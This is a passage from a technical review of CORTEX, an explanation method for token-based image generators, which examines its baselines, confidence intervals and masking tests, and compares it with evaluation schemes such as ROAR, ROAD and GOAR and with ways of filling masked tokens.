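Even ±0.20 is too narrow, because the 50 test pictures of a class all use the same list of codes. A bad list for goldfinches affects all 50. If the $d_i$ within a class have a correlation of just 0.05, the interval grows by a factor of 1.86, to ±0.36. Resampling whole classes instead of single pictures would account for this correlation.

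The convolutional extractor's lead over frequency exceeds the margin of error even where it is smallest, at 2.2 points on ViT-B/16. Even if the two masks gave different outcomes for as many pictures as the accuracies allow, the interval would be ±0.87 points, or ±1.6 with the same correlation within classes. The interval doesn't cover chance variation in training the extractor. Measuring that would require training several extractors of the same design from different starting weights and repeating the test with each.

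### What each baseline would rule out

Beating the frequency baseline shows that the extractor provides information that a simple count does not. Other baselines would rule out other ways the extractor could score well without finding what matters to the concept.

| Baseline | How it ranks tokens | What follows if CORTEX does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | At random | The test can't detect any information in the ranking |
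| Frequency | By how common their codes are in the class | Counting is enough to find the codes |
| Central position | From the middle of the grid outwards | CORTEX may only have found that subjects tend to be in the middle |
| Edges | By contrast within the decoded patch | CORTEX may only have found busy areas |
| Plain gradient | By one gradient of the extractor, without noise | Averaging over noisy copies adds nothing |
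| Integrated gradients | By gradients added up along a path from a neutral input to the real one | A standard alternative to CORTEX's gradient works as well |
| Occlusion | By the extractor's loss when each token is replaced in turn | Direct measurement finds equally good tokens |
| Attention | By how strongly each position draws on the label inside the predictor | The generator's own activity locates the tokens without an extractor |

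The frequency baseline could be stronger than the one Yang and colleagues used. They object to frequency because it picks up background, but a count can correct for that if each code is scored by the logarithm of the ratio of its share within the class to its share across all classes. Suppose a green code makes up 4 per cent of the tokens in goldfinch pictures and 4 per cent overall. It scores zero and drops out. A yellow code with 0.8 per cent in goldfinch pictures and 0.1 per cent overall scores $\log 8$, or about 2.1. This baseline needs no neural network, and CORTEX ought to beat it before anyone credits the extractor with separating bird from background.

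A frequency baseline built on token counts may do well. *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) describes an image tokenizer (an encoder, codebook and decoder without a predictor) in which images with six tokens of one code consistently show birds, and twelve tokens of another code are associated with dogs. Individual VQGAN codes may be less informative. In a visualization of four ImageNet classes, *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) found that several categories share each VQGAN code. It also found that VQ-KD, a tokenizer that learns to reconstruct another vision model's features, groups its own features by category. A frequency baseline might therefore be weak on VQGAN and hard to beat on VQ-KD.

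Central position matters particularly with ImageNet because photographers usually put the subject near the middle. Preprocessing can add to the effect, since many ImageNet classifiers take a central crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which removes the outermost ring of 60 tokens from a 256-pixel picture before the judge scores it. Random masks would waste almost a quarter of their patches on that ring. A useful control is to apply CORTEX's mask from one goldfinch picture to another. The borrowed mask has the same number of patches, clustering and central bias, but it isn't based on where the bird is in the second picture.

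CORTEX's score is itself a smoothed gradient, so it should be compared with other gradient methods. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared six such methods on three classifiers, using 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR10. They removed up to 45 per cent of the pixels in order of importance and filled the gaps with the average colour. Integrated gradients did better than the smoothed gradient on all three classifiers, while the smoothed gradient beat the plain one on two and lost to it on the third. The smoothed gradient therefore can't be assumed to be the best choice for CORTEX, even on the kind of test that Yang and colleagues chose. These results don't show which method is best, because the rankings changed a great deal when Nielsen and colleagues inserted pixels instead of removing them. For a fair comparison, every gradient method should use the same extractor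 and start from the same array of codebook vectors.

Occlusion would show whether the gradient summarizes the extractor well. It requires 256 extra runs of the extractor per picture, which is practical for a small network. If occlusion did far more damage than CORTEX at the same budget, the weakness would lie in CORTEX's gradient, not in what the extractor has learned.

Attention is the only baseline in the table that comes from the generator's predictor. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention weight by the vector that the concept's words pass on to a position, and measure the length of the result across all attention heads. A position scores highly only if it attends to the words and receives a strong signal from them. One could compute a similar score for the class label in VQGAN. If the highest-scoring tokens matched those CORTEX selects, that would be better evidence about the generator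 than another classifier's agreement.

### Four judges and one generator

Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that CORTEX works, "outperforming baselines across multiple pretrained VQGMs". The masking results don't support the word "multiple", because every picture in those tests came from VQGAN and the four pretrained models in the table are classifiers. They describe the evaluation more accurately in the introduction, as using "various pretrained classification models".

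Changing the judge can reveal that a result depends on which judge is used, as the gap between ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 does, but it can't show that the result holds for another image generator. The four rows also aren't independent experiments, because they use the same pictures and masks. If CORTEX succeeds only because of some peculiarity of VQGAN's codebook, it will succeed in all four rows.

Yang and colleagues applied CORTEX to a second generator, the text-to-image model Dalle-mini, to look for bias. They trained an extractor that distinguished pictures made with the prompt "A black doctor in the hospital" from those made with "A white doctor in the hospital" with 99.95 per cent accuracy. They kept 10 codes for each prompt and counted them in 2,000 pictures made with the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital". The codes for the white-doctor prompt appeared 8.55 times per picture, and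 those for the black-doctor prompt appeared 2.32 times.

This shows that CORTEX can run on another generator, but the study has no masking test and no baseline method. The frequency problem could also affect the counts. If the list for white doctors includes codes for pale walls or coats, those codes will be common in any picture of a hospital. Counting the same two lists in the pictures of black doctors would help test this. If the "white doctor" codes were nearly as common there, the neutral prompt's 8.55 would be weak evidence about skin colour. The model may well be biased, and Yang and colleagues report that its doctors consistently look white and male, but that is visible in the pictures without the codes.

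No published work appears to replicate CORTEX's masking test on a newer generator. The closest work takes a different approach to the same problem.

### Scores taken directly from a newer generator

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, turned the coarse-to-fine generator VAR into a classifier. They encode a photograph as tokens, let the predictor compute how probable those tokens are under each label, and choose the label that makes them most probable. This also yields a score for every token. For the token at position $(i,j)$ of scale $k$, with $r_{<k}$ standing for the coarser scales and $y$ for the label, the score is

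$$\log \frac{p\big(r_k^{(i,j)} \mid r_{<k}, y\big)}{p\big(r_k^{(i,j)} \mid r_{<k}\big)}$$

The score is positive when the label makes the token more likely. If the denominator uses a second label instead of none, the score shows, for example, why the picture counts as a little blue heron and not a goose. This two-label version is VAR's equivalent of the terms that make up an ideal extractor's odds in a row-by-row model. It needs two runs of the generator and no separately trained extractor, so it is an obvious baseline for CORTEX.

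Chen and colleagues tested these scores with insertion and deletion curves on 100 ImageNet classes, using VAR's own probability for the correct class. They compared the scores with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on partly removed inputs, and SHAP, which estimates each part's average contribution over many combinations of parts. They ran the test before and after fine-tuning VAR to separate right labels from wrong ones more sharply.

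| Model and measure | LIME | SHAP | Generator's token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, insertion (high is good) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Original, deletion (low is good) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| Fine-tuned, insertion | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| Fine-tuned, deletion | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

LIME is clearly best on the original model. After fine-tuning, the generator's own score does best, though by only 0.005 and 0.009. The best method changed even though the architecture, codebook and pictures stayed the same, which is a good reason not to generalize from one generator to others.

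After fine-tuning, the deletion area of Chen and colleagues' score rose from 0.346 to 0.605, which is worse, although they conclude that fine-tuning improved the explanations. The gap between the insertion and deletion areas is about zero for a random order when both tests use the same fill. This gap shrank from 0.50 to 0.34 for the generator's score, from 0.79 to 0.33 for LIME and from 0.42 to 0.16 for SHAP, so all three moved closer to a random order. The fine-tuned model may stay confident for longer as tokens are removed. A random baseline on each model could separate this effect from a change in the quality of the explanations, which raw areas from the two models can't do.

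### Normalizing by a random baseline

Nielsen and colleagues handled this by rescaling their accuracies so that the random baseline always equals one. The same can be done at each masking budget $b$, by dividing the judge's score after the explanation's mask by its score after a random mask of the same size:

$$R(b) = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{explanation}}(b)}{\text{score}_{\text{random}}(b)}$$

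A ratio of 1 means that the explanation does no better than chance, and lower is better. Suppose one judge's score drops from 0.45 to 0.20 under random masks and to 0.10 under CORTEX's masks, while another's drops from 0.47 to 0.42 and 0.36. CORTEX's masks lower the scores by 0.35 and 0.11, but the difference between these drops mostly reflects how fragile each judge is. Dividing each score under CORTEX's masks by the score under random masks gives 0.50 and 0.86. CORTEX still does better on the first judge, but the ratio accounts for the damage that any mask would do.

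The ratio becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero. A tester should therefore stop at a budget where random masks leave much of the score intact, and average over many random masks per picture. Reporting the difference as well as the ratio also helps, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean a drop from only 0.02 to 0.01.

Nielsen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, a popular method for making heat maps, did significantly worse than random on the deletion test. Without a random baseline, its curve would have looked like an ordinary decline.

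### A comparison across generators

Jiang and colleagues have already tested one method on several generators. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, their neutral-text replacement at the top 5 per cent of places in each generator cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 with Infinity and from 652 to 80 with HunyuanImage-3.0. However, they mainly compared it with other methods of erasing concepts, so we can't tell from those comparisons how well it would have worked at an equal number of random places.

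For CORTEX, the generators should differ in ways that might matter, ideally one at a time. Most of the figures below come from a comparison in *Tokenize Image as a Set*, and those for VAR come from Chen and colleagues and from VAR's developers.

| Model | Tokens per picture | Codes in codebook | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, large codebook | 256 | 16,384 | Repeats the original test |
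| VQGAN, small codebook | 256 | 1,024 | Changes the codebook but not the grid |
| MaskGIT | 256 | 1,024 | Fills the grid in parallel |
| ViT-VQGAN | About 1,000 | 8,192 | Has a finer grid |
| VAR | 680, over several scales | 4,096 | Works from coarse to fine |

Nominal codebook size isn't enough for comparing models, because Esser and colleagues' VQGAN leaves most of its codes unused. *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (2025) describes a tokenizer that uses about 96 per cent of its codes, because it updates all of them during training. Comparing CORTEX's results on VQGAN and on a generator built with this tokenizer would help show whether CORTEX depends on only a small number of codes being in use.

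A list of 100 codes is also a much larger share of the 973 codes that VQGAN uses (about 10%) than of a full codebook of 16,384 (less than 1%). Near-duplicates skew the comparison further. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) reports that replacing VQGAN's codes with close neighbours leaves the decoded picture almost unchanged. If ten similar codes all represent yellow feathers, each may be too rare to make the list, although together they would rank near the top. A fair test would group similar codes first, or compare lists that cover the same image area instead of lists of the same length.

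The masking budget should likewise be a share of the picture, because covering 42 tokens hides 16 per cent of a 16 by 16 grid but only 4 per cent of a 32 by 32 grid. VAR needs more care, because the single token at its coarsest scale affects the whole picture and has no patch of its own. One option is to add up the scores of all the tokens that contribute to each area and cover the areas with the highest totals. This keeps the test comparable across models, but it tests areas instead of tokens.

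VAR's codes may also be too unstable for class-wide lists. When Chen and colleagues added slight noise to a picture's encoded features, 69 per cent of its tokens changed, but the rebuilt picture looked almost the same. An explanation that names particular codes could therefore differ a lot between two nearly identical pictures.

Patch masking doesn't suit tokenizers such as TiTok, which compresses a picture into a short list of tokens, none of which belongs to a particular patch. The central and edge baselines therefore can't be applied to it. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) checked token importance in TiTok by training a simple classifier on the tokens and repeatedly removing the token whose removal reduced accuracy least. The resulting order largely agreed with a separate measure of importance. A similar test could extend the comparison to such models,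 but its results shouldn't be averaged with those of patch masking.

Each generator would need its own extractor, trained on the same number of pictures with several sets of starting weights. Every method would then get the same budgets, fills and judges, and the tester would report $R(b)$ with intervals for each generator separately. Thousands of pictures per generator would make those intervals narrow, but five generators would still be a small sample. If CORTEX and the best baseline were equally likely to win on each generator, CORTEX would win on all five about one time in 32.

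## Separating lost information from damaged images

A judge's score for "goldfinch" can fall after masking because the mask hid the bird's markings. It can also fall because the mask's grey squares make the image unlike those the judge was trained on, so the judge responds erratically. Only the first kind of drop is evidence about the explanation. The second is known as the problem of off-distribution inputs.

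CORTEX's results suggest that the problem could be large. Yang and colleagues tested all four classifiers on the same masked images, and ResNet18 lost far more accuracy than ViT-B/16. Either the classifiers rely on different features, or the holes themselves disrupt some of them more than others.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the second effect in an extreme case. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.68 per cent of intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones correctly. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with the same kind of damage, and it reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, but the first network had never learned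 to classify such pictures. CORTEX's masks cover far less of the picture, so the strangeness of the masked images may account for a smaller share of the drop there, though nobody has measured that share.

### What a random mask of equal size leaves uncontrolled

Comparing with random patches, as Yang and colleagues did, corrects for the amount of damage but not for its location or shape, and shape matters a great deal. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species. They trained a new network on each version, so the accuracies below mostly reflect lost information.

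| Share of the picture erased | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours, but a missing rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. CORTEX's control patches are scattered over the grid. If its top-ranked patches tend to cluster, which seems likely for tokens on a bird, some of its lead over random masking may come from the clustering.

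A better control would move CORTEX's mask to another part of the same picture, keeping the number and arrangement of masked patches the same. The moved mask would no longer be central, so it would help to also run the control that uses a mask from another goldfinch picture, which does stay central.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy for strangeness was to make the damage familiar. Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps.

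1. Use an attribution method on a trained classifier to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

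They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained it, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone and they began removing the useful ones.

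The main experiment used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), with five training runs for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking at every level and on every dataset. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the picture did not help. But two similar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

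CORTEX averages the gradients before taking absolute values. If the gradient at a token is +0.3 in half of the noisy copies and −0.3 in the other half, the average is zero and the token falls to the bottom of the ranking. The squared version gives it 0.09, the same as a token whose gradient is always +0.3. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels, so their result may not carry over to codebook vectors, but trying the squared version in CORTEX would take little work.

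ROAR requires many training sessions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a modest version with eight methods, five levels and three runs each, or 120 training sessions in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the study used the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test at the end is not the one the attribution method explained. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may remain elsewhere in the image.

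That second possibility can penalize a faithful explanation. Suppose a classifier recognizes goldfinches by the head alone, and an attribution method correctly marks the head. ROAR removes the head from every picture, but the new classifier learns to use the wings, so accuracy hardly drops and the method scores badly. A method that marks the whole bird scores better, even though the original classifier never used the wings. ROAR therefore measures how much class information a retrained model can learn to use from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original model used.

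The objection is weaker for a generator than for a classifier. One could retrain CORTEX's extractor on VQGAN's token maps with the top-ranked tokens missing and test how well it still recovers the label. Any class information in those maps came from the generator, so the result would describe the generator's output as a whole. It would not show how the predictor produced the tokens, and if two tokens carried the same information, removing only one would still make it look unimportant. Even so, the result would reflect the generator more directly than a drop in the score of a judge trained on photographs.

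### Masks that give the answer away

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the model can learn to predict the class from the masks themselves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good attribution method marks the object, and the test greys it out. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly by which side the grey area is on, so the attribution method appears to have failed.

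They describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after masking and filling:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who already had the filled picture.

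In the left-or-right task, nothing about the object survives, so the first term is 0 bits. The mask completely determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. With grey filling, the mask is visible in the picture, so knowing it separately adds nothing and the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. With a fill that blends in perfectly, the picture reveals nothing about the class, but knowing the mask would still determine it, so the third term is 1 bit and the total is correctly 0.

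The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. For one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs.

Noisy linear imputation is a less conspicuous way to fill in missing pixels. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the method solves for all of them together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise to stop a network from learning to spot the filled-in pixels by how closely they match the average.

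Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
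| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining the model barely changed the rankings of attribution methods once the removed pixels were filled in well, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

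The better fill also changed how the methods ranked. For integrated gradients, when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour, averaging over noisy copies came last of four variants, behind the squared version. With the noisy linear fill, it came first and the squared version came third. The case for squaring CORTEX's gradients therefore depends on the fill, and CORTEX would have to compare results with and without squaring under more than one fill.

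The linear fill probably wouldn't hide CORTEX's masks, because it works best when a missing pixel has surviving neighbours. A missing token leaves a hole of 16 by 16 pixels, which the linear fill replaces with a smooth blur. Forty adjacent missing tokens would leave a large smooth blob in the middle of the plumage.

CORTEX's published test is less exposed to the leak because its judges never trained on masked pictures, so they couldn't learn which mask goes with which class. A retrained extractor could learn this. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test, Eval-X, that may avoid this problem. Eval-X trains one evaluation model on images with each pixel masked at random half of the time. The extractor could train on randomly blanked tokens in the same way. Random blanks don't depend on the class, so the extractor couldn't learn to infer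 the class from them, and a single training run would serve for every explanation method.

### Blurring an explanation improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo attacked removal tests from another direction. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that altering a signal without access to its source can't add information about the source. Let $A$ be the map of importance scores that an attribution method produces for a picture $X$, let $\tilde A$ be the same map after blurring, and let $Z$ stand for the classifier and the attribution method. Then

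$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier. If blurring improves a method's score, the improvement must come from something else.

One study ran ROAR and ROAD on three datasets, with nine kinds of importance map and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons per test. Applying a slight Gaussian blur to the maps improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value in a map with the largest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Even without added blur, methods with smoother maps scored better, and smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

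They also constructed a case with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the class is the colour of the first. An attribution map marks one of the two, depending on the model. Removing the marked pixel deletes the first pixel half of the time, so the best possible accuracy after retraining is 75 per cent. If the map is processed so that it always marks the first pixel, it no longer contains any information about the model, but accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the score improves.

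The blurring experiments are weaker evidence against the score than they seem. Blurring an importance map adds no information about the model, but it might still improve the map's ranking of the pixels, just as removing the grain from a photograph can make objects easier to find. If it does, the blurred map deserves its better score. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score isn't by itself evidence of more information about the model. The random rectangles are stronger support for that claim, because they contain no information about any model and still do far more damage than scattered pixels.

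This may also help to explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the methods that did worse than random selection removed pixels spread widely over the picture.

Token masks are made of blocks, so they can't scatter individual pixels, but the blocks themselves can still be scattered or clumped. One could smooth CORTEX's 16 by 16 grid of importance scores to make the masks more clumped, then repeat the masking test. If the new masks did more damage, a fair comparison between CORTEX and another method would have to include how clumped each method's masks are.

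### Removing a direction instead of a pixel

Park and colleagues object to removing pixels at all. First, they argue that the result depends on the coordinates. If two classes differ slightly in each of a hundred pixels, the test has to remove all hundred, but if the same pictures were described using coordinates in which one number captured the combined difference, removing that number would be enough. Second, they argue that removal is all or nothing. If either of two pixels is enough to tell the classes apart, accuracy falls only when both are gone, so the test can't show whether a method ranked them in the right order.

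The proposed alternative, GOAR, treats the importance scores as a direction and subtracts them from the picture, which weakens the important features gradually instead of cutting them out. The result no longer looks realistic, so GOAR adds some noise and uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to make it realistic again. A new classifier then trains on the altered pictures, and the test counts how many it misclassifies at one or more strengths of the change.

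Park and colleagues mixed a known correct direction with increasing amounts of random noise in an artificial dataset with 64 features. GOAR gave worse scores to the noisier versions, while ROAR and ROAD scores didn't distinguish between them. On two real tabular datasets and one synthetic one, where a simple model supplied correct importance scores, GOAR's results correlated positively with all six measures of correctness, while ROAR's correlated negatively with all of them. ROAR did badly even though these problems are easy compared with ImageNet.

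The repair step is essential. Without it, every attribution method scored worse than random directions, because the retrained classifier could identify the class from the unrealistic traces that subtraction left behind. Masks leak class information in a similar way.

Little of this transfers directly to tokens. Subtracting a gradient from a codebook vector almost never produces another code, and rounding the result to the nearest code may just restore the original. CORTEX's importance score also discards the direction and keeps only the magnitude. Park and colleagues grant that removing pixels is acceptable if the goal is to rank individual pixels. A token explanation ranks positions in a grid, so removing positions is reasonable as long as something sensible fills the gaps.

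### Rewriting the gaps in language

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh faced the same question with language models in 2024. They had a second model, the editor, fill the gaps with new words. To build editors, they masked 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens in labelled texts and trained language models to restore the original from the masked text and its label.

To test an attribution method, they had a language model classify a text, masked the 10 per cent of tokens that the method ranked highest, and gave the editor the rest along with the *second* most likely label. If the editor's version didn't change the model's answer, they masked another 10 per cent, up to half of the text. The fewer tokens they had to mask before the answer changed, the more faithful they considered the method.

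They also checked how natural the altered texts were. They measured the probability the classifying model assigned to each of 200 original texts, and counted an altered text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of these. The table shows the share of altered film reviews that were off-distribution, as a range across three attribution methods. It covers two versions of the model, one with extra training on the task and the other a general-purpose chat version.

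| What replaced the important tokens | Task-trained model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor's new words (three editors) | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Nothing (tokens deleted) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A placeholder for unknown words | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| A mask symbol | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Nothing (attention to the tokens blocked) | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

On the general-purpose model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, but the rankings from the other fills did not agree. On the task-trained model, the rankings from all the fills agreed. It would still be risky to conclude that training for their task makes ImageNet judges reliable with any fill. Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 was also trained for its task, and its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent.

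The method distinguished some explanations from random choices of tokens. On film reviews, with the task-trained model and the smallest editor, the simplest gradient method had to mask 33.5 per cent of the tokens on average to flip the answer, compared with 44.6 per cent for random tokens and 45.7 per cent for integrated gradients. On news topics with the general-purpose model, no method consistently beat random. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may flip the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the classifying model, in which case the flip doesn't show that the masked words mattered in the way a reader would assume.

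Their naturalness check could be adapted to VQGAN, whose predictor assigns a probability to every token map, by comparing the probabilities of altered and untouched maps. This would show whether an altered map is normal for the generator, but not whether the decoded picture is normal for a judge.

More recent papers give different advice on how to handle the removed squares. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, recommends blocking attention to them when the classifier is a vision transformer, instead of filling them with a fixed value or noise. This would suit ViT-B/16, whose squares coincide with VQGAN's patches. But blocking attention did considerable harm in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's general-purpose model, so it needs checking on each judge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) favours fills from a generative model, but notes that this second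 model also needs validating.

### Five ways to fill a gap in a token map

A token explanation already comes with a generative model, so the second model needn't be new. It is still unknown whether that generative model's own codes make the best fill. The comparison below follows from how the models work, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

| Fill | Which network has to cope with it | Main weakness |
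|---|---|---|
| Grey patch in the finished picture | Judge | Hard edges, and a mask that anyone can see |
| Average code vector | Decoder, then judge | Usually matches no code |
| Random code | Decoder, then judge | Doesn't fit its surroundings |
| The predictor's own mask token | Predictor | The decoder can't draw it |
| Codes resampled from the predictor | Decoder, then judge | May restore the goldfinch |

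The average code vector may not be neutral, because the decoder was trained to decode individual codes and it is unknown how it renders a vector halfway between feathers and sky. VQGAN also leaves most of its codebook unused, so a plain average would consist mostly of vectors that the decoder never receives. Weighting each code by how often the generator uses it would avoid this second problem.

Random codes have the same problem if the tester draws them from the whole codebook. Drawing them from other generated pictures gives codes the decoder was trained on, but a piece of brick wall in a wing is still strange, and the decoder will blend some of it into the surrounding feathers. The brick could also add evidence for another class. Averaging over many draws reduces the influence of any one code but doesn't make the pictures more natural.

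MaskGIT's predictor was trained with blank positions, so a blank is an ordinary input to it. Researchers can therefore blank the top-ranked tokens and measure how much less certain the predictor becomes about the others. This doesn't measure the effect on the picture, because the decoder needs a code at every position. VQGAN's row-by-row predictor has no blank token.

That leaves resampling, where the predictor chooses new codes for the gaps to fit everything around them. MaskGIT can do this in a few passes. In a row-by-row model it is much harder, because the new code has to suit the tokens after it as well as those before it:

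$$p(s_i \mid \text{all other tokens}, c) \propto \prod_{j \ge i} p(s_j \mid s_{<j}, c)$$

Each candidate code for position $i$ takes one run of the predictor over the whole map. With 973 codes in use, that is 973 runs for a single gap. For 40 gaps the sampler has to visit each in turn, at 38,920 runs per round, and go round several times until the new codes suit each other as well. Considering only the likeliest few codes at each position would cut this considerably. (Letting the predictor redraw every later token is simpler, but that is a causal test of the generator and answers a different question.)

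### When the fill restores the goldfinch

If the tester removes a goldfinch's head and uses the predictor to fill the gap, the predictor will most likely draw another goldfinch's head, because the label is still "goldfinch" and the body is still yellow with black wings. The judge's score then stays the same, which suggests that the head didn't matter, even if it did. This error is more likely when the fill looks more natural.

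Withholding the label helps, and the arithmetic shows by how much. Let $r$ be the tokens that remain, $k$ a code that might fill the gap, and $p(c \mid k, r)$ the probability that an ideal extractor gives to the concept. If the fills come from the generator without regard to the label, their average is

$$\sum_k p(k \mid r)\, p(c \mid k, r) = p(c \mid r)$$

This average is exactly the probability of "goldfinch" given only the remaining tokens, so the drop from the original score measures what the missing token added. Conditioning the fills on the label raises the average, because the label makes codes that suggest a goldfinch more likely.

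For instance, suppose a goldfinch's head and another finch's head are equally likely without the label, and give extractor scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.5, a drop of 0.4 from the original picture's 0.9. With the label, the goldfinch's head has a 90% chance of appearing, so the average is 0.82 and the drop is only 0.08. The test now measures a fifth of the earlier effect, even though the head is just as important.

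Neither version solves the problem of redundancy. If the wing alone identifies the species, the remaining tokens are enough to restore the goldfinch with or without the label. This correctly shows that the head adds no further information about the species, but the generator may still have used the label when it drew the head. Removing all of the explanation's tokens at once reduces this problem.

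Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoided restoration by giving their editors the rival label, and the same method could separate lost information from damage in pictures. The tester fills the same gap twice, once under "goldfinch" and once under "house finch". Both fills come from the same predictor, so the damage from redrawing should be similar. If the judge's score for "goldfinch" drops from 0.80 to 0.76 with the first fill and to 0.35 with the second, about 0.04 of the second drop comes from redrawing and 0.41 from the label. Repeating this with the mask elsewhere in the picture would show whether the label makes more difference at the positions the explanation picked than at others.

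The second fill still has a flaw, since a house finch's head on a goldfinch's body looks unnatural. The result also depends on the rival label. If the label is "teapot", it might have no effect because nothing in the remaining tokens suggests a teapot, or the predictor might draw something so out of place that the judge is again evaluating a damaged image.

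## Replacing tokens and decoding the image again

A tester can replace one token's code in the token map and run the decoder again. This tests part of the generator, whereas covering a patch of the finished picture doesn't involve the generator at all. If the new code turns a goldfinch's black wing grey, the decoder was drawing the wing partly from that token, and no classifier is needed to confirm it. The new picture also shows any changes outside the token's own patch, which a patch mask can't capture.

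This test still doesn't involve the predictor. In a row-by-row generator, a different code early in the grid would probably have led the predictor to choose different codes afterwards, but decoding again keeps those later tokens fixed. The test therefore measures how a token affects the pixels given the rest of the map, and the predictor may hardly ever produce the edited map.

### CORTEX's search through the codebook

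CORTEX's second method replaces tokens rather than ranking the ones a picture already has. The user chooses a target concept, a starting token map and a region of the grid, and the method searches for replacement codes in that region that maximize the extractor's probability for the target.

Trying every combination is impossible, since even a region of 16 positions allows $16{,}384^{16} = 2^{224}$ of them. Following a gradient would be faster, but it needs values that can change gradually, and a position either has a code or doesn't. Yang and colleagues get around this with Gumbel-softmax. They keep a matrix $P$ with one row per position and one column per code, and each row is a probability distribution over the codebook.

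1. For each position, draw a random number $g_k$ for every code $k$ from the Gumbel distribution and add it to $\log p_k$. The code with the highest sum wins. This is equivalent to sampling a code with the probabilities in the row.
2. Give the extractor the vectors of the winning codes, $E$, and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}(P) = -f_y(E) + \alpha \lVert E \rVert^2$. The second term penalizes long vectors.
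3. To get a gradient, treat each all-or-nothing choice as if it had been the soft mixture
$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$
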